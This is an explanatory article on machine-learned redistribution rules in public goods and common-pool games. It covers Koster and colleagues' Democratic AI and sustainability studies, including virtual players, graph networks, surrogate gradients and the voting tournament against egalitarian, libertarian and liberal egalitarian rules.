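# Machine-learned rules that promote cooperation in social dilemmas

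## What is a social dilemma, and what does it mean for a machine to learn the rules?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. Fishing crews who share a bay face one, and so do neighbours who share the upkeep of a road. The outcome depends a good deal on the rule that determines what each person receives, given what people do. Economists call such a rule a mechanism, and for decades they have worked out mechanisms by hand. Since about 2020, some researchers have instead trained a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, to find the rule, first with simulated players and then with groups of people who play for money. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work.

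### Two kinds of dilemma

The public goods game is simple enough to work out on paper. Each of *k* players starts the round with an endowment of coins and decides how many to pay into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by a number *r* and splits the result equally among all *k* players, including those who paid nothing. A player with endowment *e* who contributes *c* therefore ends the round with

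*e* − *c* + (*r*/*k*) × (the sum of everyone's contributions).

Each coin contributed becomes *r* coins for the group, but the giver gets back only *r*/*k* of a coin. The game is a dilemma when *r* is greater than 1 but smaller than *k*, because every contribution then benefits the group as a whole but leaves the giver worse off.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, set *k* at 4 and *r* at 1.6, so that each coin returns 0.4 to its giver. With 10 coins each, and players who give either everything or nothing, the outcomes are these:

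| Players who give all 10 coins | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 16 | – | 64 |
| Three | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| Two | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| One | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| None | – | 10 | 40 |

A player who switches from giving everything to giving nothing gains 6 coins, whatever the other three do. The player ends with 22 coins instead of 16 if the others all give everything, and 10 instead of 4 if they all give nothing. The switch costs each of the others 4 coins. Someone who benefits from the others' contributions but gives little or nothing is called a free rider, and in this game free riding always pays. If all four players reason this way, each ends with 10 coins instead of the 16 they would have had if everyone had given everything.

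Another social dilemma involves a common-pool resource, a shared stock that users draw down and that runs out if they put too little back or leave too little to regrow. Fisheries and forests are the usual examples. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, add the example of a government fund for new companies, which has less to lend to later founders if earlier ones do not repay. Unlike the public goods game, which starts afresh every round, a common pool carries over, so one greedy round leaves less for everybody afterwards, and a group can exhaust the pool permanently.

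### What people do without a machine

A purely selfish player would contribute nothing to a public fund. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, report that people who play only once typically contribute between 40 and 60 per cent of their endowment. When the same people play anonymously for ten rounds, contributions fall to rather low levels.

Fehr and Fischbacher attribute the decline to the mix of players. Many people are reciprocators, who give more when they expect others to give more, while some never give anything. In their illustration, players begin by expecting the others to contribute 80 per cent, but contribute only 50 per cent on average themselves. Expectations then drop to 50 per cent and contributions to about 30, and both keep falling until expectations match contributions. This can happen without anyone becoming more selfish. Contributions don't always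 keep falling, though. In the experiment reported in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024), groups with no means of sanction played 40 rounds, and their contributions fell, recovered about halfway through and then fell again.

Punishment can raise contributions. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, economists at the University of Zurich, added a second stage to the game, in which players could pay to have others fined. A selfish player would never do so, since punishing costs money and brings none back. People punished anyway, and Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that the further a free rider fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished. Sigmund (2007), in *Punish or perish?*, describes Fehr and Gächter's best-known experiment, from 2002, which had six rounds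 without punishment and then six with it. The experimenters reshuffled the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Contributions fell in the first six rounds and rose in the second six, even though punishers could never profit from a free rider's later contributions.

However, both the player who fines and the player who is fined lose money, and Sigmund notes that average income was usually lower in rounds with punishment than in rounds without it. The hope is that the threat of a fine will later be enough on its own. The effect of punishment also depends on who is playing. For *Antisocial punishment across societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some this was enough to cancel the benefit of punishment.

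In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to play under sanctions. Their 84 participants played in groups of 12 for 30 rounds, and at the start of each round every person picked one of two versions of the game. In both versions, contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. In one, players could then spend a token to take three tokens from somebody or to give somebody one. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Giberson (2006), most people avoided the sanctions at first but later switched to that version. By the last round, 93 per cent had chosen the version with sanctions, where they contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average, against 3.2 in the version without. Because players chose which version to play, part of that gap may come from differences between the people in each.

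In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five of the seven met every criterion the team had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of participants ended up choosing sanctions, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, people under sanctions did not earn reliably more than the rest. But contributions were far higher under sanctions in all seven laboratories. This is a good record for a laboratory finding in social science, although all seven sites are in Europe, and Herrmann and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it would replicate as well elsewhere.

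The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities outside the laboratory have solved common-pool problems for generations, in places such as the mountain meadows of Törbel in Switzerland and the irrigation districts around Valencia. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists features that such arrangements share, including clear boundaries around the resource and its users, shares that match the labour or money people put in, monitors who check on users, and a say for most of those affected in changing the rules. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* adds that the users themselves develop the institutions that last, and that failed commons usually lack them. This is a pattern across cases, and some of the successful communities may have been easier to govern from the start.

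In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reports that participants in an experiment overharvest less and earn more together when they can talk to each other, although standard game theory predicts that talk without enforcement should change nothing. She also cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world as evidence that governments do not always manage such resources better than their users do.

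### Rules, designers and the rational player

All these remedies need players who can fine one another, move elsewhere, talk or rewrite the rules. In the 2025 study, Koster and colleagues ask what remains possible when players can do none of that, and there is only an outsider whose only role is to decide who gets what. This outsider, called the designer or social planner, is a person or program that sets the rule and does not play.

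The equal split in the public goods game is itself a rule, and a designer can replace it. Suppose each player instead gets back exactly 1.6 times what she put in. Contributing everything is then each player's best choice, so the dilemma disappears, although the designer has changed only the payoffs and not the players. If some players start with more coins than others, they can contribute more, and the gap between rich and poor widens.

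Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for such rules systematically. Its textbook success is an auction. Suppose two buyers want the same painting, and only they know what it is worth to them. If the seller fixes a price and gives the painting to whoever claims to value it most, both will exaggerate. If the winner pays her own bid, both will bid less than the painting is worth to them, hoping for a bargain. Under a third rule, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A buyer's bid then affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. If she bids less than the painting is worth to her, she risks losing it at a price she would gladly have paid. If she bids more, she risks paying more than it is worth to her. Each buyer therefore does best to bid exactly what the painting is worth to her, and it goes to the one who values it most.

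This method is attractive because it offers a guarantee. An economist who assumes that every player works out and does what is best for herself can calculate the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing her choice alone. The economist can then pick a rule whose equilibrium is good, without running an experiment. But the guarantee holds only if the assumption does, and Tacchetti and colleagues describe several cases where the method fails.

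Designing rules from theory is difficult, and even an auction with two bidders and two items remains only partly solved. Repeated games can also have more than one equilibrium. In a fishery where the same crews meet year after year, everyone holding back can be an equilibrium, but so can everyone overfishing. The theory doesn't predict which one a given group will end up in, which is what a designer wants to know. People also differ from the players the theory assumes. They look only a step or two ahead, their choices are noisy, and many of them like even shares when contributions were uneven. In the public goods game, the theory predicts that selfish players will contribute nothing from the first round, but actual players start by contributing about half their endowment and then react to each other. A designer who relied on the prediction would miss that early goodwill and the chance to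 keep it going.

Economists can drop the assumption of perfect rationality if they simulate the players on a computer. In most such simulations, though, the researcher writes the rule by hand, say as a formula with one or two adjustable numbers, and tries different settings, so the search covers only the kinds of rules that someone has already thought of.

### How a network learns a rule

A neural network greatly widens that family of rules. It takes as input each player's endowment, what each has contributed and, in a common-pool game, how much of the pool is left, and it outputs a payout for each player. The network's adjustable values are arbitrary at first, and so are the payouts. The training program runs many games, scores the results, shifts the values slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. The learned rule is the function the network computes when training stops,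 which turns contributions into payouts just as a hand-written formula does. The network could arrive at an equal split or at payment in proportion to contributions, but most of the rules it could learn have no name.

People choose the score, and much of the politics is in that choice. The same network trained on a different score would generally learn a different rule. In the 2022 study, Koster and colleagues trained the network to win votes from the players. In the 2025 study, the score was the surplus, which there means the total number of coins that all players kept for themselves over all rounds.

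The technique for raising the score is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a number that measures how well it went, and becomes more likely to do the things that earned high numbers. This suits the problem because nobody knows the best rule, and the program can learn without being shown a correct answer. However, it needs far more trials than any researcher could run with paid volunteers.

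Simulated players can stand in for real people, and one way to make them is imitation learning. A program sees records of real games, predicts what each person will do next, and is corrected when its prediction differs from what the person did. The result is a virtual player, a network that contributes roughly as a person would in the same position. The alternative is a rational player, which adjusts its contributions to raise its own payoff. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that both kinds can predict poorly in conditions unlike those they learned from, and a newly learned rule is bound to create some of those unfamiliar conditions.

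Learning the rules of a game is different from training the players to cooperate. A large line of research does the latter, training several networks as players in a shared simulated world and observing whether cooperation emerges. There the programmer can alter the players directly, whereas a designer working with human players can change only the payoffs of their choices. If people cooperate more under a learned rule, they do so because they noticed how it rewarded their choices and found cooperation worthwhile. In the 2022 study, players received detailed instructions about the game but had to discover each way of sharing by playing under it.

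### Measuring the result

Researchers judge a rule partly by how much the group earned and partly by how the earnings were divided. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one person has everything. It is the sum of the gaps between every pair of people, divided by the product of the number of people and the total they hold. For example, the most unequal endowments that Koster and colleagues used in 2022 were 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. Three pairs differ by 8 coins and the other three not at all, so the gaps add up to 24. The four people hold 16 coins in total, so the coefficient is 24 divided by 64, or 0.375. The study reports it as 0.38 and compares it to the inequality of present-day Russia.

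The Gini coefficient measures how evenly a surplus is shared, not how large it is, so in a social dilemma a low Gini is a good result only when the surplus is also high. In the worked example above, the group with a lone free rider ends on 22, 12, 12 and 12 coins, a Gini of about 0.13, while the Gini is 0 both when everyone gives and when nobody does. Koster and colleagues found the same problem in their 2025 common-pool experiment, where inequality was lowest under the rules that let the pool collapse, because by then nobody was getting anything.

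## How is a rule trained on simulated people?

Koster and colleagues followed the same procedure in both of their studies. They recorded groups of people playing under a range of rules and trained virtual players to imitate those people. They then trained a second network, which sets the rule, on simulated games among the virtual players. After training, they froze the rule, tested it on new people, and added the new games to their records so they could repeat the cycle with better virtual players.

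The researchers could in principle have trained the rule on live groups instead. In the 2022 study, Koster and colleagues call this prohibitively costly and time-consuming. The training program adjusted the rule 10,000 times, and for each adjustment it simulated 512 pairs of games and counted 2,048 votes, or about 20 million votes in all. A real participant needed at least 20 minutes to play the games and cast one vote, so collecting that many votes would take almost 7 million hours of play. Even at £1 a vote, it would cost £20 million. The 2025 rule took even more training, with 500,000 adjustments on batches of 256 simulated games, yet Koster and colleagues report that all their computing ran on a single graphics processor within 24 hours. Live training would also have put the first few thousand groups under rules that were close to arbitrary.

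### Recording people

The 2022 game is the four-player public goods game described earlier, played over ten rounds. One player, the head player, receives 10 coins every round, and the other three, the tail players, receive equal endowments that are usually smaller. The virtual players learned from pilot experiments with about 4,000 people. In the study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) count 4,809 ten-round games in this training set. All players had equal endowments in 966 of these games, and the largest group, 1,271 games, used endowments of 10, 5, 4 and 3.

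When a participant dropped out of a pilot game, a program that contributed at random took their place. The published paper reports "a handful" of games with drop-outs, but according to the preprint, only 2,491 of the 4,809 games kept all four people to the end, so nearly half had at least one drop-out. The team excluded the program's choices from the training data but kept those of the people playing with it, who may have been reacting to its random contributions.

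The 2025 game has a common pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, the rule offers every player part of the pool. Each player keeps some of the offer and returns the rest, which grows by 40 per cent. The team first recorded 303 games under hand-written rules. Most of these rules lay between equal offers and offers in proportion to what each player had last returned, and one divided the pool at random. The team then trained a prototype network on those games and recorded another 234 under the prototype, for a total of 537. The rules had to vary because a virtual player can only learn reactions that people showed in the recorded games. If everyone had received equal offers, the data would not show how people respond when a rule stops offering them anything.

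### The virtual players

The 2022 virtual player takes in 16 numbers after every round: each player's endowment, contribution, contribution as a fraction of endowment, and payout. It outputs 11 probabilities, one for each possible contribution from 0 to 10 coins in the next round. The program rules out contributions larger than the player's endowment and draws one of the rest at random, according to the probabilities.

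A network that predicted a single number would be simpler but would imitate people badly. In the first round, most head players gave nothing, half or everything. If the network predicted the average, around 5 coins, simulated free riders and full contributors would both give about half. A list of probabilities can assign high probabilities to 0, 5 and 10 coins and low ones to the amounts in between.

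The virtual players also need a memory, since people react to more than the previous round. Both studies use recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers from one round to the next and update them each time. The 2022 network has a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent layer with learned gates that control how much old information stays and how much new information enters. Memory also lets a single network, trained on all the participants, imitate many kinds of people. For example, after a virtual player has contributed nothing for three rounds, the network can make a fourth such round very likely, as it would be for a committed free rider.

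The training penalty for each decision, called the cross-entropy loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the contribution the person really made. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 3.0 if it was 0.05. The program adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over all recorded decisions. Koster and colleagues added two small terms to the 2022 loss, one for how spread out the predictions are and one that penalises large values inside the network. Such terms are commonly used to help prevent a network from memorising its training data.

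They then checked the network on games played by 384 new people, in conditions as close as possible to those of the planned experiment. These included endowments of 10, 6, 6, 6 and 10, 8, 8, 8, which were absent from the training data, according to the preprint. The team also used these 384 people's games to choose the size of the layers and the speed of learning, so the check somewhat overstates how well the resulting network performs.

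The 2025 study needed different virtual players because players in its game divide a changing offer rather than a fixed endowment. The network therefore predicts what share of the offer a player will return. It gives a probability to each of ten equal bands between 0 and 100 per cent. The program takes a band and picks a random point within it. If the offer is 50 units and the band is 60 to 70 per cent, the virtual player returns between 30 and 35 units. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2025 study, lists the layer sizes, which are included in the table below. The network's memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM.

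| | 2022 virtual player | 2025 virtual player |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs each round | 16: every player's endowment, contribution, contribution relative to endowment, and payout | 9: the current offer to every player, every player's last contribution, and the size of the pool |
| Memory | LSTM with 16 numbers | GRU with 64 numbers |
| Output | Probabilities for 0 to 10 coins | Probabilities for ten bands of the offer |
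| Training | 30,000 updates on batches of 512 | 700,000 updates on batches of 256 |
| Basis for choosing the final version | Prediction error on 384 new people | Surplus in simulated games under hand-written rules |

The difference in the last row is important. In 2025 the team kept four snapshots of the network from different points in training, choosing those that produced a high surplus under the hand-written rules and a low one when the pool was divided at random. People may well behave like that, but the snapshots chosen this way may not be the ones that predict people best. The choice could favour virtual players who cooperate a little too readily under a sensible rule, and only a test on real groups could show whether it did.

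For every simulated game, the program filled the four seats by drawing from the four snapshots with replacement, so the same snapshot could appear more than once. Using several snapshots helps because any single imitation will have quirks that no person shares, and a rule trained against it alone could raise its score by exploiting them. The protection is limited, though, because four snapshots of the same network probably share many quirks. In 2022, Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on rational players, which require no human records, to test whether imitating people was worth the extra work.

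### How a virtual player votes

In the 2022 experiment people played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The virtual players had to vote too, and for this the team used a formula and not a network. Pilot data suggested that votes depended mostly on relative payout, which is the payout a player received from the fund divided by that player's endowment. Let *a* be the sum of a player's relative payouts over the ten rounds under rule A, and *b* the same sum under rule B. The probability that the player votes for A is then

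*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−1.4 × (*a* − *b*)]).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives 0.5 when the two rules pay the same and approaches 1 as A pays more. Its slope, 1.4, sets how sharply the votes respond to a difference in pay. Koster and colleagues report that a wide range of slopes led to similar rules.

Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, and over ten rounds rule A pays each tail player 2 coins more than rule B but pays the head player 6 coins less. Both rules then pay out the same total. For a tail player, *a* − *b* is 2/4, or 0.5, and the chance of a vote for A is 1 / (1 + exp[−0.7]), or about 0.67. For the head player, the difference is −6/10, or −0.6, and the chance is about 0.30. Rule A can therefore expect 3 × 0.67 + 0.30, or about 2.3 of the four votes, compared with 2 if both rules paid every player the same. Training for votes therefore pushes a rule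 towards paying the tail players more, up to the point where the head player contributes so much less that the tail players earn less too.

The formula leaves out the coins that a player did not contribute. If all four players contribute one more coin each and split the proceeds equally, each payout rises by 1.6 coins, but each player's income rises by only 0.6. Virtual voters therefore respond more strongly to a rule that increases contributions than they would if they voted on income.

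The later human votes partly support the formula. Koster and colleagues analysed votes between their learned rule and four rivals, and relative payout was their only measure that reliably predicted votes in all four contests. But in two of them, the absolute payout in coins was statistically the stronger predictor, and something outside the model also moved votes towards the learned rule. The formula reasonably approximates how people voted, but its errors will affect any rule trained on it.

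### The network that sets the rule

An ordinary network would calculate the payouts with separate adjustable values for each seat, so it might pay the person in seat 2 less just because of the seat. Both studies use a graph network to avoid this.

A graph network represents each player as a point, or node, and links every pair of players in both directions. In the 2022 study a node starts with three numbers, the player's endowment, contribution and contribution relative to endowment. One function, φₑ, then computes a message from each sender *s* to each receiver *r*, and another, φᵥ, updates the receiver from its own numbers and the sum of the incoming messages:

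message(*s*→*r*) = φₑ(*s*, *r*)

new *r* = φᵥ(*r*, the sum of all messages to *r*).

The full version also passes around a summary of the whole group. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) explains that the network reuses the same functions for every node and every link, so the order of the players makes no difference. A sum doesn't depend on order either. If two players swap positions, their payouts swap too and nothing else changes, a property called equivariance. It guarantees that two players who did the same thing from the same starting point get the same payout. The network can still treat a rich player differently from a poor one, because endowment is among its inputs.

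The 2022 rule runs two graph networks in sequence, and the second ends with one number *z* per player. A function called softmax converts these numbers into shares of the fund:

share of player *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃) + exp(*z*₄)).

The shares are always positive and add up to 1, so the rule divides the whole fund without creating or destroying coins. If the network's outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first player's share is about 0.475 and each of the others gets about 0.175. With 20 coins contributed, the fund is 32 coins, so the first player receives about 15.2 coins and each of the others about 5.6. A share can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the rule can give a free rider almost nothing.

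Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the 2022 rule no memory. It uses only information from the current round, so someone who gave nothing in round 3 and everything in round 4 gets the same round 4 payout as someone who gave everything throughout, if the others' contributions are the same. This makes the rule easier to describe and keeps it from building a record on anyone, but it also rules out punishment that lasts beyond the round.

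The 2025 rule does have a memory, a GRU inside the second graph network. The rule's inputs are the previous offer to each player, the amount each returned, and the size of the pool. It has five outputs where the 2022 rule had four, and the fifth is the share that stays in the pool. If the shares are 0.2 for each player and 0.2 for the pool, and the pool holds 150 units, each player is offered 30 and 30 stay in the pool. In the first round the network's inputs are the same for every player, so it makes them equal offers. The option to hold some units back seemed sensible for a resource that can run out, although the hand-written rules that did best in the pilot games always offered the entire pool.

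It isn't clear how much the memory contributed. A version of the 2025 rule trained without it was only slightly less effective. The team called the graph structure crucial for a strong rule, but their evidence is a comparison with prototypes that lacked both a graph structure and careful tuning, so the tuning may explain some of the difference.

### What the training maximises

In the 2022 study the score for a pair of simulated games is the expected number of votes for the learned rule:

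*J* = *P*₁(A) + *P*₂(A) + *P*₃(A) + *P*₄(A),

where *Pᵢ*(A) is the probability, from the voting formula, that player *i* votes for the learned rule A over its opponent B. The opponent stayed the same throughout training: it was the hand-written rule that had won a tournament among virtual players. That choice requires a strong rival to be known beforehand, and Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, count this among the strong assumptions that methods of mechanism design make.

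In the 2025 study the score is the total surplus:

*J* = the sum over rounds *t* and players *i* of (*eᵢ,ₜ* − *cᵢ,ₜ*),

where *eᵢ,ₜ* is the offer to player *i* in round *t* and *cᵢ,ₜ* is the amount the player returns. At first sight this appears to reward a rule for getting people to return nothing. But if the rule offers all 200 units in the first round and everyone keeps everything, the score is 200 and the pool is gone for good. If the players keep two sevenths of each offer instead, the rest grows by 40 per cent and exactly refills the pool. They then keep about 57 units in every round and nearly 2,300 over the whole game. The score therefore rewards patience without any separate term for sustainability.

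A coin counts the same towards total surplus whoever keeps it, so one player with 2,000 coins and three with none would score as well as four players with 500 each. In the vote score, a coin paid to a tail player with an endowment of 4 raises that player's relative payout two and a half times as much as it would for a head player with 10. Once a player is almost certain to vote for the rule, paying that player more adds very little to the score. The 2022 objective therefore favors rules that spread payouts among voters, while under the 2025 objective equality could arise only because it helped keep the pool full.

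### Finding the direction of improvement

To improve the rule, the program must calculate how the score would change if it slightly raised or lowered each adjustable value in the rule network. These rates of change together form the gradient.

A change in the rule affects the score in two ways. First, for given contributions, it changes the shares, which change the payouts, which change the voting probabilities. Each step is a smooth function, so calculus gives the rate of change. Second, payouts influence what players contribute in the next round. Calculus can't be applied directly to this effect, because each contribution is a whole number of coins drawn at random. Suppose a virtual player has a 30 per cent chance of contributing 7 coins, and the program draws a 7. A slightly more generous rule might have made that chance 31 per cent, but the number drawn would most likely still be 7. A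 program that used only the smooth part would learn how to divide a given fund but not how the division affects the size of the next one, which is the central problem in a social dilemma.

Koster and colleagues handled this in 2022 with what they call a surrogate objective, a formula whose only purpose is to have the right gradient:

*S* = *J* + ⊥(*J*) × Σᵢ Σₜ log *p*(⊥(*cᵢ,ₜ*)), with *t* running from 2 to 10.

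Its symbols mean the following:

- *S* is the surrogate, which the program differentiates in place of the score.
- *J* is the score for the pair of games, the expected number of votes.
- *cᵢ,ₜ* is the contribution that the program drew for player *i* in round *t*.
- *p*(*cᵢ,ₜ*) is the probability that the virtual player had given to that contribution, and log is the natural logarithm.
- Σᵢ Σₜ means adding up over all four players and over rounds 2 to 10. Round 1 drops out because players choose their first contributions before the rule has paid anybody.
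- ⊥ is the stop-gradient. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes it as a function that leaves a number as it is but has a gradient of zero everywhere, so the program treats whatever is inside as a constant.

Differentiating *S* gives two terms:

gradient of *S* = gradient of *J* with the contributions held fixed + *J* × Σᵢ Σₜ gradient of log *p*(*cᵢ,ₜ*).

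The first term is the smooth part. The second replaces the missing slope of the contribution with the slope of its probability, which exists because the probability varies smoothly with the payouts that the virtual player received in earlier rounds. Multiplying by *J* gives more weight to choices from games that went well, so the program shifts the rule towards payouts that would have made those choices more likely. At this stage, the program adjusts only the rule, not the virtual players.

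A small example shows that this works. Suppose one player gives everything with probability *q* and nothing otherwise, and the rule gets 3 votes if the player gives and 1 if not. The expected score is 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, so it rises by 2 for each unit of *q*. The program doesn't have this formula and works from one draw at a time. When the player gives, the second term is 3 × 1/*q*. When the player doesn't, it is 1 × −1/(1 − *q*). Weighting these values by their probabilities, *q* and 1 − *q*, gives an average of 3 − 1 = 2, which matches the rate above. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015), the source of the method, proves in general that differentiating a surrogate of this kind gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient.

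An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. With *q* at 0.5, each draw in the example gives either 6 or −2, so the program would need many draws before their average settled near 2. Koster and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting the batch's average score from *J* before computing the estimate. In the example the average score is 2, so the scores become 1 and −1, and the estimate is 2 either way (1 × 2 or −1 × −2). In real games the subtraction doesn't remove all the noise, but it reduces it for the same reason.

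For the 2025 study, Koster and colleagues give no such formula. They describe using a software component for the virtual players' choices that lets the program compute gradients from the drawn values themselves, which is possible because a share of an offer, unlike a number of coins, can vary continuously. But this doesn't quite fit their written account of the virtual player, in which the network always takes its most likely band. A small change in the probabilities would usually leave that band the same, so the program would have no gradient to use. Presumably the program drew the band at random, as the 2022 program drew the number of coins.

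Both studies compute the gradient from simulated play, so an estimate that is unbiased for virtual players may still point the wrong way for people. The risk grows as training moves the rule away from the rules in the records. During this stage the virtual players also react to each other's simulated choices, with no human data to correct them, so an early mistake can carry through the rest of a game.

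### Testing the rule and starting again

The team tried to avoid a rule that worked only in a narrow setting. In the 2022 study, each batch of simulated games covered eight different endowments for the tail players, including several that the experiment never used. In the 2025 study, the program saved a copy of the rule every 50,000 updates, and the team kept the copy that produced the highest surplus among virtual players, which came from update 300,000 of 500,000. A high simulated score was weak evidence that the rule worked, because the team had trained the rule to raise that score and then picked the best copy. So Koster and colleagues stopped training each rule and had new groups of people play under it for money, alongside groups or rounds under rival rules.

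Those games then became training data. The pilot games for the 2022 study already included some played under earlier versions of its learned rule, the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM). In the 2025 study, the team built the first full rule from the original 537 games, and testing it brought the total to 990. They used these to train larger virtual players, with a memory of 512 numbers instead of 64, and kept eight snapshots instead of four. They then trained a second rule on groups of four drawn from the eight. The virtual players had now learned from people who had played under a successful learned rule, so simulating how people behave when a rule shuts them out for a few rounds and then lets them back in involved less guesswork.

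## Which way of sharing a public fund did people vote for?

HCRM had won votes from virtual players. Koster and colleagues then tested whether people would vote for it over three well-known ways for a group to share what it produces, and later over human referees. They used the ten-round public goods game described earlier, which multiplies the fund by 1.6. The head player received 10 coins a round, and the three tail players each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. The computer assigned these positions at random, so nobody had earned the larger endowment.

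### Three ideas of a fair share

The three rival rules come from an old argument about what people should be held responsible for. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2005) sets them out for an experiment in which students invested money and then proposed how to divide the joint proceeds. A strict egalitarian holds people responsible for neither effort nor talent, and divides everything equally. A libertarian holds them responsible for both, and gives each person what they produced. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible only for what they can choose. The students chose how much to invest, but chance set their rates of return, so a liberal egalitarian would divide the total in proportion to the amounts invested.

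In the public goods game every coin grows at the same rate, and luck enters through the endowment. Koster and colleagues therefore turned the three ideals into these rules:

- Strict egalitarian: each player gets a quarter of the fund.
- Libertarian: each player gets 1.6 times what she contributed.
- Liberal egalitarian: the players divide the fund in proportion to the fraction of her endowment that each contributed.

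Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4. The head player contributes 5 coins and each tail player contributes all 4. These 17 coins become a fund of 27.2. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player's fraction is 0.5 and each tail player's is 1. The fractions add up to 3.5, so the head player gets one seventh of the fund (0.5/3.5) and each tail player gets two sevenths.

| Rule | Payout to the head player | Payout to each tail player | Head player ends with | Each tail player ends with |
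|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The head player contributed the most coins, so the libertarian rule pays her the most, and she ends the round with twice as much as anyone else. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the share of their coins they contributed, which almost closes the gap. But it leaves the head player with 8.9 coins, and she would have kept all 10 if she had contributed nothing. If she notices, she may stop contributing, and the tail players would then have much less to share.

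### The tournament

Koster and colleagues wanted to know which hand-written rule would be hardest to beat. To search for it, they wrote a formula with two adjustable numbers, *v* and *w*, that produces all three rules and everything in between. They call this space of rules the ideological manifold. The payout to player *i* is

*yᵢ* = *v* × *yᵢ*(relative) + (1 − *v*) × *yᵢ*(absolute),

where

*yᵢ*(absolute) = *r* × [*w* × *cᵢ* + (1 − *w*) × *c₋ᵢ*]

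*yᵢ*(relative) = *r* × (*C*/*P*) × [*w* × *ρᵢ* + (1 − *w*) × *ρ₋ᵢ*].

Here *cᵢ* is the player's contribution in coins, *ρᵢ* is the same contribution as a fraction of her endowment, and *c₋ᵢ* and *ρ₋ᵢ* are the corresponding averages over the other three players. *C* is the sum of all contributions and *P* is the sum of all fractions. Multiplying by *C*/*P* turns fractions back into coins, so the payouts always add up to the fund.

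The number *v* sets whether the rule counts contributions in coins (*v* = 0) or as fractions of endowment (*v* = 1). The number *w* sets how much a player's own contribution counts compared with everyone else's. With *w* = 1, only her own contribution counts, which gives the libertarian rule when *v* is 0 and the liberal egalitarian rule when *v* is 1. With *w* = 1/4, all four players' contributions count equally, which gives an equal split whatever *v* is. The head player in the example then gets 1.6 × (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 4) = 6.8 coins. Values of *w* below 1/4 are perverse because they pay more to players who give less. At *w* = 0 and *v* = 0, the head player would get 6.4 coins and each tail player about 6.9, even though the head player gave more.

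Virtual players then played under pairs of these rules and voted between them. In their preprint, Koster and colleagues report results for nine rules, with *v* and *w* each set to 0, ½ or 1, using votes estimated from 4,096 simulated games. The liberal egalitarian rule won every contest. It took about 65 per cent of the votes against rules with *w* = 0, about 58 per cent against rules with *w* = ½, and 53.3 per cent against the libertarian rule. The runner-up, halfway between libertarian and liberal egalitarian, lost to it with 49.4 per cent.

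The tournament also had no cycles, in which one rule beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, leaving no clear champion. Liberal egalitarian was the only Nash equilibrium, meaning that if two designers competing for votes both picked it, neither could gain by switching to another rule in the space.

The champion beat the runner-up only narrowly, so the tournament settled *w* much more firmly than *v*. Virtual voters clearly favoured rules that counted their own contribution, but were nearly indifferent between a rule that measured it entirely relative to endowment and one that did so only by half. The champion is the best only among the rules the formula can produce. Unlike HCRM, none of these has a contribution threshold below which a player gets almost nothing.

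### Ten rounds with each referee, then a vote

Koster and colleagues recruited players in the UK and the USA through two crowdsourcing platforms. Players met in live groups of four and made their choices without seeing each other's. They played ten practice rounds under an equal split, then ten rounds with "referee A" and ten with "referee B". One referee was HCRM and the other was a rival rule, and their order varied between groups. According to the researchers' summary for general readers, players did not know either referee's rule in advance.

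After each round, players saw what everyone had contributed, what an equal split would have paid, and what the referee paid instead. Before playing under either referee, they knew they would vote on which one to keep for four more paid rounds. The session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8.

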